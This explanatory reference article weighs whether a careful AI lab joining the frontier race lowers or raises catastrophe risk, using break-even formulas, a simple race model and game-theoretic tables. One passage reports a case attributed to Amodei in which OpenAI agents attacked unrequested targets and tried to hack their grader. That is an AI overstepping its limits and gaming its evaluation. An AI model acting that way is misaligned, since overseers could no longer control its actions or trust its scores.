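# A Careful AI Lab's Entry into the Race: A Safer Likely Winner Against a Faster, Tighter Race

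## Why a careful lab's entry has two opposite effects

Several companies are competing to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability at most intellectual work. Some of the people who fear this technology most have responded by founding companies to build it; OpenAI and Anthropic both began with safety among their stated aims. People have long disputed whether such a company makes the world safer by joining the race. Its entry gives a careful developer a chance to finish ahead of a less careful one, but it also adds a competitor, which can make everyone go faster and check less.

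The *careful entrant* is a developer that joins the race with the stated aim of building advanced AI more safely than its rivals would. The *incumbents* are the developers that would be racing whether or not it joined. The *winner-identity effect* is the fall in risk because the entrant sometimes wins instead of a less careful incumbent. The *aggregate-speed effect* is the rise in risk because its entry makes the whole race faster and tighter.

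### Labs, winners and catastrophes

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its main input is *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so a lab can move faster by taking compute away from safety research.

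The argument about entry needs "winning the race" to mean being first to build a system so capable that whoever controls it can largely decide what happens next, including whether anyone else gets to build one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss this possibility for states in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Some writers they cite think the first to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world, while others think spies would soon pass the advantage to its rivals. The disagreement matters because if several labs reach dangerous capability within weeks of one another, and any one of their systems could cause a disaster, a careful lab's coming first does not protect anyone from a careless lab that comes second.

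The disaster here is loss of control. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses a chess analogy to explain why this gets worse as systems improve. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's, and people supervising a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a small real case in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries about a swarm that is equally misaligned and more capable.

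This sort of danger accumulates, so researchers measure it as a *hazard*, the rate per unit of time at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

### The argument for entry

The case for joining assumes that someone will build advanced AI whether or not the careful developer takes part. In a passage that Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted, Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety.

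In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed. Whether people lose control of a model depends, in his view, on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If the entrant would do these things better than the incumbents, the chance of catastrophe falls whenever it wins in an incumbent's place. The entrant does not have to be the favourite or safe in any absolute sense, as long as it is safer than the lab it displaces.

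On this view, staying out accomplishes very little. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause in AI development but objects to demands that careful companies stop alone, with no plan for what happens if the race continues without them. Zvi Mowshowitz describes and criticizes this position in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He starts from the premise that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

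Defenders of entry also claim benefits that do not depend on winning. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some of the worst safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety techniques work only on large models, so safety researchers need to be where the large models are. Amodei adds what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals can adopt published safety methods, and companies become more interested in a responsible practice when recruits say they chose another employer because of it. He claims that a company run this way can lower total risk below what it would be if the company "didn't exist", and denies that the plan is to rush out safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

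Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, disputes the opening premise, arguing that nothing about the AI future is inevitable because regulation shapes what companies find it profitable to build. He may well be right, but the argument for entry can still hold, since it requires only that the incumbents would not stop merely because one developer stayed out of the race. The premise does not settle when the incumbents would finish or how much care they would take.

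### The reply: one more racer

Critics argue that entry itself changes the race, because the entrant hires researchers, buys chips and releases products that its rivals have to match. Defenders acknowledge this. Anthropic's 2023 statement warned against letting safety-motivated research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further and argues that a company that races to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top induces others to run both races. If the "top" is still far below what safety requires, as he believes, that is a bad trade. He also points out that a lab can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks it would have less influence there. They therefore disagree partly about how much of the good a careful lab does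 depends on its being in front.

Each side is making a claim about the *counterfactual*, the world in which the entrant stayed out, which nobody can observe. Comparing the race today with the race before the entry is a poor substitute, since money and chips would have poured into AI anyway. Removing the entrant from today's race and holding everything else fixed doesn't work either. Its researchers would have worked somewhere else, perhaps for an incumbent, its investors would have put their money into something else, and the incumbents would have set their pace against different competitors.

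Economists call the result of that last adjustment an *equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by departing alone. At a concert where the whole audience is standing, anyone who sits down sees only backs, so everyone stays standing, although they would all see just as well if they all sat. In a race among labs, an equilibrium is a set of speeds and safety budgets in which each lab is doing the best it can given what the others do, though every lab may dislike the result. When another lab joins, the old choices may no longer be the best ones, so the labs adjust until they reach a new equilibrium. The effect of the entry is the difference between the old equilibrium and the new one.

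People disagree about whether the labs are like that audience. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, from September 2026, describes executives and researchers who see a race they cannot safely slow on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everybody. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, strongly rejects the idea that all the developers wish they could slow down but feel forced to race, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. If incumbents race because a rival is close, they will race harder when another one enters. A careful entrant does less harm if incumbents would race at full speed even without rivals, because they have little speed left to add.

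### Earlier arrival and race tightening

A race can get worse because it ends sooner or because the people in it take less care. These are separate problems, though they often occur together.

The first of these is *earlier arrival*. Suppose a town expects a chemical plant to open in three years and is using the time to train a fire brigade. A second construction crew joins the site, takes no short cuts, and the plant opens after two years. The plant is as well built as it would have been, but the brigade has lost a year of training. Safety research for AI is like the brigade's training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's picture, in which safety research extends the range of systems that developers can handle safely while AI research as a whole advances the frontier of capability. Racing leaves less time for safety research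 at each level of capability, so, other things equal, developers reach every level knowing less about how to control their systems.

*Race tightening* is the part of the aggregate-speed effect that comes from labs cutting safety work because a rival is closer. Suppose two reporters are chasing the same story. Each would normally call three people to confirm it, but hears that the other is about to publish and calls only one. The story comes out at nearly the same time as it would have otherwise and is more likely to be wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same sequence among AI companies, in which one reduces its safety testing to deploy faster, the others feel pressure to match it, and all end up spending less on safety than they would prefer while holding much the same positions in the race.

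An entrant can speed up AI progress without leading rivals to cut safety work, or the reverse. The forum post *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* makes this point about leaked research. If a lab publishes a technique that makes models stronger, rivals may progress faster, but the publication gives them no reason to skimp on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave before release). A lab that launches a competing product just before a rival's planned release might lead that rival to cut a few weeks of testing, yet barely change the date on which anyone builds a decisive system. The two effects can also reinforce each other, since a lab can move compute from safety to capability.

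### What the answer depends on

Five quantities decide which effect is larger, and a single break-even condition ties them together.

The *win probability* is the chance that the careful entrant builds the decisive system first. The obvious way to raise it is to spend more on capability research, but this is awkward for defenders of entry because that spending also makes the system arrive sooner.

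The *risk gap* is the chance of catastrophe if an incumbent wins minus the chance if the entrant wins, at the same race speed. A careful lab may still be dangerous. In a post that Axios quoted, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's 2023 scenarios suggest that the gap should be widest if alignment is hard but soluble. If it is easy, even careless labs will probably manage it. If it is practically impossible, building carefully does not help, but a careful lab can still usefully gather the evidence for stopping.

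The entry also brings the finish forward, usually by fewer months than the entrant's own output would suggest. This is partly because some of its people and chips would otherwise have gone to an incumbent, and partly because speed responds weakly to effort. In Gan's calibration, a lab that cuts the share of its compute going to capability research from 50 to 25 percent finishes the final stretch of development in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this small because the lab's stock of compute keeps growing in the meantime.

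The *value of a month* is how much one more month before arrival lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe; a value of 1 percent means that a month's delay takes 0.01 off the total. The value can be negative if safety researchers learn nothing useful in the extra month, because the month then only adds time spent living with a dangerous system. It also changes with the date. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, whereas an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could now reduce the risk greatly. If he is right, an entrant that sped up the field in its early years did less damage per month than one that speeds it up now.

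The last quantity is how much rivals cut safety because of the new lab's entry, though its entry might instead lead them to improve safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but counts in its favour that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

### Four kinds of evidence

Formal models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions their results depend on. In Gan's scenario, which he does not present as an estimate, three racing labs finish in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend this to 69 months. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the disaster has no effect on whether a player waits or deploys, because the same disaster term appears in every player's payoff and cancels when a player compares waiting with deploying. But if a careful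 entrant believes a rival's system is more likely to fail than its own, the term no longer cancels, and fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to race. A lab's position in the race also matters. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firm that is behind always races, while the firm ahead may go a chosen distance past what is safe and then pause until safety or its rival catches up.

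Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and players were more likely to keep choosing it after both players had chosen it. This is direct evidence for one mechanism behind race tightening. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in a company with a board, a safety team and billions of dollars at stake, and it has no bearing on the risk gap.

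Races outside AI, such as those between scientists chasing the same discovery, affect real careers, and researchers can measure afterwards how fast the rivals worked and how good the results were. The comparison with AI is limited because a rushed paper mostly hurts its author and the people who rely on it, whereas a rushed AI system puts everyone at risk.

The labs' own record covers the actual race, but it can't show what would have happened without the entrants. Labs' actions also deserve more weight than their announcements. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on technology companies' long habit of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. And since no AI system has yet caused the catastrophe at issue, the record offers only indirect measures of the risk gap, such as how long a lab tests a model before release or how often the model misbehaves in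 tests.

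## The break-even condition for entry

Both effects of a careful lab's entry can be measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk, and comparing them takes four numbers. Let q0 be the chance of catastrophe if the lab stays out. If it enters, the race speeds up, and the lab wins with probability p. The chance of catastrophe is then c1 if the lab wins and q1 if an incumbent wins.

With entry, the overall chance of catastrophe is (1 − p) × q1 + p × c1. Subtracting q0 and collecting the terms in p gives

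change in risk = (q1 − q0) − p × (q1 − c1)

Here q1 − q0 is the aggregate-speed effect, and p × (q1 − c1), the win probability times the risk gap, is the winner-identity effect. They cancel when

break-even p = (q1 − q0) / (q1 − c1)

and entry lowers risk whenever the entrant's chance of winning is higher than that.

In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent without the entrant. With it, the chance is 23 percent if an incumbent wins and 11 percent if the entrant wins, which happens 30 percent of the time. The faster race adds 3 points of risk. The chance of a better winner removes 30 percent of the 12-point gap, or 3.6 points, so risk falls by 0.6 points to 19.4 percent. The break-even value of p, the entrant's chance of winning, is 3/12, or 25 percent. This entrant is not far above it, and one with a 20 percent chance of winning would have raised risk by 0.6 points.

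This is a stricter test than the usual argument for entry, which requires only that the entrant be safer than the lab it displaces. If c1 were 21 percent, the entrant would be two points safer than its rivals in the new race but riskier than they would have been in the old one, so even a guaranteed win would leave the world worse off. Entry can reduce risk only if the careful lab, in the faster race, is safer than its rivals would have been with more time and less pressure. If it is only slightly safer, it also needs a high chance of winning. With c1 at 19 percent, it would need a 75 percent chance to break even.

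### Dividing the total between the two effects

The 0.6-point figure is solid, given the inputs, but the 3.0 and 3.6 are less so because they depend on which change the calculation applies first.

The calculation above first speeds up the race, which raises risk from 20 to 23 percent, and then lets the entrant win some of the time, which lowers it to 19.4 percent. The steps can also be taken in the reverse order. If the entrant would carry a 10 percent risk at the old speed, letting it win 30 percent of the time in the old race lowers risk from 20 to 17 percent, a gain of 3.0 points. Speeding up the race then raises risk to 19.4 percent, a loss of 2.4 points. The net gain is again 0.6 points, but the gain and the loss are both smaller than in the first calculation.

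The discrepancy arises because the faster race widens the risk gap from 10 points to 12. Those 2 extra points, multiplied by the 30 percent chance of winning, give 0.6 points that exist only because both things happened. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares this kind of joint effect to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. Crediting whichever ingredient goes in last would attribute the pleasure of drinking it to the water on some days and to the powder on others.

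Banks have the same trouble when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how analysts swap in the new inputs one at a time and note the change at each step. The changes add up exactly to the total in any order, but the amount attributed to each input depends on the order. The paper's main remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an input's contribution over all possible orders. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) justifies averaging on the grounds that, in theory, no order is preferable to any other. The entry example has two changes and therefore two orders, which average to a gain of 3.3 points and a loss of 2.7.

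Another option is to list the joint effect separately. Then the faster race alone raises risk by 3.0 points, the better winner alone lowers it by 3.0, and the entire net benefit of 0.6 points comes from the joint effect.

Gan attributes the gap in catastrophe probability between labs that race and labs under a common rule to two causes. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The order in which he removes these causes can change which one looks larger. Removing the competition first closes 91 percent of the gap, while removing it second closes 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. When he lowers the scenario's chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and competition becomes the smaller cause.

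For entry, there is some reason to count the effect of speed first. Mei and Lin warn that the intermediate steps have to describe something that could happen. If speed comes first, the intermediate step is a world where a newcomer joins and is exactly as careless as everyone else, which is easy to imagine. If identity comes first, it is a world where the entrant wins 30 percent of the time but the race is no faster, which could happen only if the entrant took all its speed from the incumbents. The order doesn't affect whether the gain exceeds the loss, because the difference between them is the same either way. Only claims about the ratio of the two effects need a statement of the method.

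### A simple race

The break-even formula treats p, q1 and c1 as if they could vary independently. In a real race they move together, since a lab fast enough to have a good chance of winning is also fast enough to make the race end much sooner. The following model, which is deliberately crude and original to this reference, links them.

Together, the incumbents finish at random at a constant rate, as in economists' classic models of patent races, so after three years without success they are no closer to finishing than on the first day. Without the entrant, they would take T years on average. The entrant also finishes at a constant rate, equal to s times the incumbents' original combined rate.

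Next comes the risk. If an incumbent finished today, the chance of catastrophe would be A. If it finished t years from now, the chance would be A × e^(−σt), where σ is the *safety learning rate*, the rate at which safety research lowers the risk of a system built at a later date. A σ of 0.2 takes about 18 percent off the remaining risk each year. Averaging over all the dates on which the incumbents might finish gives

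q0 = A / (1 + σT)

With T = 5 and σ = 0.2, the average is half of A. A system that arrived after exactly five years would carry 37 percent of A, but the average is higher because the incumbents sometimes finish early, before anyone has learned much.

Some of the entrant's speed may come out of the incumbents' speed, and the *diversion share*, δ, is the fraction that does. After entry the incumbents run at 1 − δs times their old speed, and the total speed of the race is 1 + (1 − δ)s. The entrant's chance of winning is its share of the total:

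p = s / (1 + (1 − δ)s)

Finally, the *relative risk* k is the entrant's chance of causing catastrophe if it wins, as a fraction of an incumbent's at the same date. An entrant with k = 0.5 is half as dangerous. Risk with entry is then

A × (1 − δs + ks) / (1 + (1 − δ)s + σT)

The numerator adds up everyone's speed, giving less weight to the entrant's because it is safer. The denominator is the total speed of the race plus the amount people learn while waiting. If s is zero, the expression reduces to q0.

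Entry helps if this is less than q0. Multiplying out both sides and cancelling what they share leaves

(k − δ) × s × (1 + σT) < (1 − δ) × s

The entrant's size, s, appears once on each side and drops out. What remains is

k < (1 + δσT) / (1 + σT)

So the sign of the effect doesn't depend on the entrant's size. This surprised me less after I thought about one particular moment in the race, which should also help readers who distrust the algebra.

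Suppose δ is zero and the entrant finishes before the incumbents. Had it stayed out, the incumbents would have taken another T years on average, and safety research would have cut the risk to 1/(1 + σT) of its current level by the time they finished. The entrant's finish is an improvement if its own risk is below that reduced level. This comparison is the same on every date, and a bigger entrant only makes such finishes more frequent.

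With T = 5 and σ = 0.2, the limit on k is 0.5 when δ is zero, so the entrant has to be at least twice as safe as the incumbents. The table gives the limit for other cases. If σ is still 0.2, σT = 0.5 means an average wait of two and a half years, and σT = 2 means ten years.

| Diversion share δ | Limit on k, σT = 0.5 | Limit on k, σT = 1 | Limit on k, σT = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
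| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0 | none |

The model can reproduce the invented example from the start of the section. If A is 40 percent, q0 is 20 percent. An entrant with about 41 percent of the incumbents' original speed, which draws 13 percent of its own speed from them, wins 30 percent of the time and raises q1 to 23 percent. If c1 is 11 percent, the entrant's k is about 0.48, below the limit of 0.57, so it meets the break-even condition.

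The entrant's size still determines how much entry helps or harms. With δ = 0, an entrant with k = 0.3 lowers risk by 0.9 points at a quarter of the incumbents' speed, and by 2.7 points at the same speed as all of them together. An entrant with k = 0.7 raises risk by the same amounts.

In this model, the claim that AI is "coming regardless" is a claim about T, the average time the incumbents would take without the entrant. If they would take 20 years, σT is 4 and the entrant must be five times as safe as they are. If they would take one year, it needs to be only about a sixth safer. People who disagree about whether a lab should have joined may simply disagree about T. They may also disagree about σ, which is about 1.03 a year in Gan's illustrative scenario. That value lowers the limit at T = 5 to 0.16.

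### How the incumbents respond

The results in the table depend heavily on the diversion share. At δ = 1, the entrant moves effort from careless labs to a careful one without speeding up the race, so any k below 1 is enough to lower the total risk. If δ is above 1, because the entrant hires away people whom the incumbents cannot replace, entry slows the race, and even an entrant slightly more dangerous than the incumbents could lower the total risk.

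When δ is negative, the incumbents speed up in response to entry. With σT = 1 and δ = −1, each unit of speed the entrant adds makes its rivals speed up by another unit, and even a perfectly safe entrant only breaks even. In general, the limit reaches zero at δ = −1/(σT), so the more people would learn by waiting, the smaller the reaction needed to cancel the whole benefit of a careful lab's entry.

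Gan's model suggests how rivals respond when a lab slows down a little. If the labs start out level, the rivals slow down too when the commercial prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab is worth without it, where N is the number of labs, and speed up when it is less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down too. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value, and with five, more than fifteen times. By the same reasoning, a lab that speeds up is more likely to make its rivals speed up when there are few labs than when there are many. The result covers small changes by a lab already in the race, so it is only a hint about how rivals would respond to a newcomer.

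For a large change, he has one of three labs cut its research to almost nothing, and the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. In reverse, a third lab that goes from near-idleness to full speed pushes the other two from 35 to 50 percent. By his formula for arrival dates, each of them then arrives after 18 months instead of about 20. If one treats these dates as average waiting times in the simple race, δ is between −0.2 and −0.3, which would lower the limit in the central case from 0.5 to between 0.35 and 0.4. This translation between models is rough, but it suggests that rivals' responses can matter without being dramatic.

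Labs respond to their beliefs about rivals as well as to prizes. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier models in which a lab that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. A newcomer that talks up its progress could therefore push the leading incumbents to invest more in capability and discourage the weak ones, and δ would be the sum of both reactions.

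### Why a small entrant is the most likely to do harm

So far the incumbents have changed only their speed. To add race tightening, suppose that δ is zero and that an incumbent's risk at any given date rises by a fraction τ merely because a rival has appeared. The limit becomes

k < 1/(1 + σT) − τ/s

where k still compares the entrant with the incumbents as they were before they cut corners. Now the entrant's size matters. With τ at 5 percent and an entrant a quarter as fast as the incumbents combined, τ/s is 0.2 and the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

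| Entrant's speed s | Win probability p | Limit on k, no tightening | Limit on k, τ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

When the entrant is small, the incumbents still win most of the time, so their extra carelessness affects most outcomes and the entrant's care affects few. In the top row, the entrant has a tenth of the incumbents' speed, and its entry would bring no net benefit even if its system were perfectly safe. An entrant smaller than that does net harm however careful it is.

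The same formula can also support the case for entry, because τ can be negative. If a small lab's example led the incumbents to cut their risk by 5 percent, the limit for the lab in the second row would rise to 0.7. A small entrant's effect on other labs' behaviour therefore matters far more than the safety of its own system.

This argument assumes that incumbents react to a rival as soon as it exists. They may instead ignore a small newcomer and react only when it gets close. If τ grows in proportion to s, then τ/s is constant and the entrant's size again drops out of the condition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some support to this possibility, because its participants behaved less safely when they were behind, and a tiny entrant puts no incumbent behind. But the entrant itself is behind, so the pressure to cut corners may fall on the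 lab that was supposed to be careful, which would raise k instead of τ.

The forum post *pause from behind losing heroically* applies similar reasoning to a lab already in the race. A laggard that will lose whatever it does might as well stop and convince the leader that it has stopped, which lowers the risk of an AI takeover. Under certain conditions, the leader's best reply is to pause too. In the terms used here, the laggard's p is close to zero, so by stopping it gives up almost none of the winner-identity effect and may undo some of the tightening it caused.

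### Care costs speed

A careful lab can usually become more careful by slowing down. This lowers c1 and widens the risk gap, but it also lowers p, and the gain from entry is p times the risk gap.

Formal models often include a tradeoff between safety and the chance of winning. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives each player a choice between the most capable version of a technology it can build and a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version is likelier to win the race and likelier to cause a disaster that harms both sides. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a team's score is its capability minus its spending on safety, and the highest score wins.

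The simple race shows how this plays out. With δ = 0 and no tightening, the reduction in risk from entry is

A × (L − k) × s / (1 + σT + s)

where L is the limit on k. Use A = 40 percent and σT = 1 again, and begin with an entrant at s = 0.3 and k = 0.4. It wins 23 percent of the time and lowers risk by 0.52 points. Suppose it gives up a third of its speed to get k down to 0.3. It wins only 17 percent of the time, but it now lowers risk by 0.73 points. If it then halves its speed again and gets k down only to 0.25, it wins 9 percent of the time and the benefit falls to 0.48 points. Neither maximum care nor maximum speed is best. And if the incumbents also became 5 percent riskier merely because the entrant was there, all three versions would do harm.

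A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, derives a general rule for such choices. A lab should move resources from safety to capability only if the proportional fall in its chance of building a safe system, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than the proportional loss it expects if its rival wins. In the original example, for a lab that cares only about avoiding catastrophe, one more point of win probability lowers the overall risk by 1 percent of the 12-point gap, or 0.12 points. The entrant's own risk counts only in the 30 percent of cases where it wins, so that risk could rise by 0.4 points before it cancelled the gain.

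The post also considers a careful lab facing a fast and reckless rival. As the careful lab copies more of its rival's recklessness, its chance of winning rises linearly to one half and its safety advantage falls linearly to zero. A commenter corrected the post's original answer, showing that the careful lab should speed up only if its chance of winning is below one quarter. A lab starting at 10 percent would give up three eighths of its safety advantage to reach one quarter.

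This rule overstates the value of speed because it ignores earlier arrival. In the post, a lab that moves faster only takes wins from its rival, but in the simple race it also brings the finish forward for everybody. If the race's speed did not change, an entrant with s = 0.25 and k = 0.4 could accept about 0.67 points of extra risk in its own system for one more point of win probability. Counting the lost safety research time cuts that to about 0.12 points. The entrant's k is only 0.1 below the limit of 0.5, and letting it rise to 0.45 halves the good that each win does, so a lab that cuts corners "just enough to stay competitive" can use up its margin quickly.

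The post's rule also implies that a lab that wrongly believes it is safer than its rival should move resources away from capability, since each extra win replaces a better outcome with a worse one. Any lab founded on the belief that it is unusually careful therefore has an interest in checking that belief.

### The assumption that matters most

The simple race assumes one winner, constant rates of arrival, and a risk that occurs only once, when the decisive system arrives. It also holds σ fixed, which could be an important omission because an entrant might improve safety research for everyone. An entrant with s = 0.25 and k = 0.5 exactly breaks even in the central case, with total risk at 20 percent. If its research also raised σ from 0.2 to 0.22, total risk would fall to 19.1 percent. Whether it would have to race to do that research is a separate question.

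Assuming constant rates makes the condition for entry stricter, because it implies that whenever the entrant finishes, the incumbents were still five years away on average. If the incumbents were instead certain to finish in year five and the entrant beat them by a year, the world would lose one year of safety research, and the entrant would need only a k below e^(−0.2), or 0.82. A careful lab therefore does much less damage by narrowly winning at the end of a close race than by winning unexpectedly early.

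If risk builds up over time instead of coming all at once when advanced AI arrives, the finish date matters less than how long the world spends with dangerous systems. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, danger depends on how far the most capable lab is ahead of what safety can handle, and it continues even while that lab pauses. An entrant that trails the leader therefore adds no danger directly and can do harm only by changing what the leader does.

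The assumption of a single winner matters most, because the winner-identity effect depends on it. If a careful winner instead prevents only a fraction φ of the danger the incumbents would have created after it won, then with δ = 0 and fairly small risks, the limit on k becomes φ/(1 + σT). In the central case, a winner that prevents half of that danger must have k below 0.25, and one that prevents none of it can only add to the risk. Even this limit is lenient, because it ignores the danger the entrant adds when it finishes second.

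Gan's model is at that unfavourable end. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, and the prize for coming first is commercial, so winning gives a lab no power to prevent accidents at other labs. Defenders of entry therefore have to argue both that the entrant would be more careful and that a careful winner could and would use its lead to make the others safe.

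## One-shot race models with more and less careful teams

In the simple race, each lab's care was a fixed number, but real labs adjust their care in response to one another. Game theorists often study this with one-shot models, in which each team chooses a level of safety once and the race then ends. These models do not represent time, so they cannot show a race ending sooner, but they can show race tightening and whether a careful lab stays careful.

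### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). The paper describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, drawn uniformly from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and only the winner builds an AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

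A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.1, a weak team that skips its safety work easily beats a strong team that does it. If μ is 10, recklessness seldom changes who wins.

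The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other. In every case safety cannot go above 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (en) |
| Only its own capability, c | c / (e(n − 1) + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | for the winner, the gap between the top two teams divided by e |

The formula in the top row takes a few steps to derive. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it is also less safe in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en).

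More teams make this number smaller. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding a team raises risk whenever μ is below e(n + 1). Above that, every team keeps full safety with or without the extra team. If every team's capability is public, adding a team raises risk whenever there is any enmity, because the gap between the top two teams tends to be smaller in a larger field.

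In the private case, where a team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and colleagues write that more teams will "certainly" make things worse at low μ. By their own formula, though, an added team raises risk there only if e is greater than 1/(n² + n + 1), which is 1/7 when a third team joins two. Below that threshold, teams barely mind losing, so they don't cut corners to beat the newcomer, and its arrival makes it more likely that the winner is a capable team with little need for shortcuts.

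When μ is high, this second effect can outweigh the first even between bitter rivals. Adding a third team lowers the risk once μ exceeds 0.75 × (1 + 2e)³ / (1 + e)², provided e is above about 0.18. This threshold is about 2.7 at e = 0.5 and 5.1 at e = 1. Here is the chance of disaster at e = 0.5 when a third team joins two others.

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
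| Its own capability | 56% → 63% | 8.3% → 7.4% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% → 53% | 16% → 22% |

The only fall is less than one point. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think dividing them would be useful only in very specific situations.

The analysis so far does not include a careful team. All the teams have the same payoffs and follow the same rule, so an entrant is exactly as dangerous as an incumbent of the same ability. The risk gap is zero by construction, and entry matters only through its effect on every team's safety level.

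### A race worked by hand

Suppose that everyone's capability is public and e is 0.5. The leader has a capability of 0.9 and the follower 0.5.

If the leader plans a safety level of s, the follower must make up a gap of 0.4 to win, so its own safety level has to be just under s − 0.4. That level is also its expected payoff from winning, while letting the leader win gives it 0.5s. So the follower will undercut the leader whenever s − 0.4 is more than 0.5s, that is, when s is above 0.8. The leader chooses 0.8 and the follower 0.4, which ties their scores at 0.1. Ties go to the leader, so it wins, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

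Now an entrant with a capability of 0.7 joins, with the same payoffs as its rivals. It is 0.2 behind the leader, so it will undercut whenever s is above 0.4. The leader has to drop to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. The published formula also gives 0.4, which is the gap of 0.2 divided by 0.5. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives a formula for the runner-up, whose safety is 1 − e times the leader's. That puts the entrant at 0.2, half as safe as the leader.

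The leader still wins, so the entrant's win probability in the break-even condition is zero. Entry therefore has no winner-identity effect, and the tighter race adds 40 points of risk.

If the entrant has the same capability but its rivals know that it will keep full safety whatever they do, the leader can ignore it. The entrant scores 0.7 − 1, or −0.3, while the leader scores 0.1 even with safety at 0.8. The follower is again the only team that might undercut the leader on safety, so the leader stays at 0.8 and the risk stays at 20 percent. Using the gap between the two most capable teams in the published formula would again give a safety level of 0.4, which is wrong here because the formula assumes that the second team is willing to cut corners. The correct gap is between the leader and the nearest team that is willing to do so.

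So this careful entrant does no harm and no good. Moving it up and down the field gives a fuller picture.

| Entrant's capability | Risk if it has its rivals' payoffs | Risk if rivals know it keeps full safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% (old leader wins) | 20% (old leader wins) |
| 0.7 | 60% (old leader wins) | 20% (old leader wins) |
| 1.0 | 80% (entrant wins) | 20% (old leader wins) |
| 1.2 | 40% (entrant wins) | 30% (old leader wins) |
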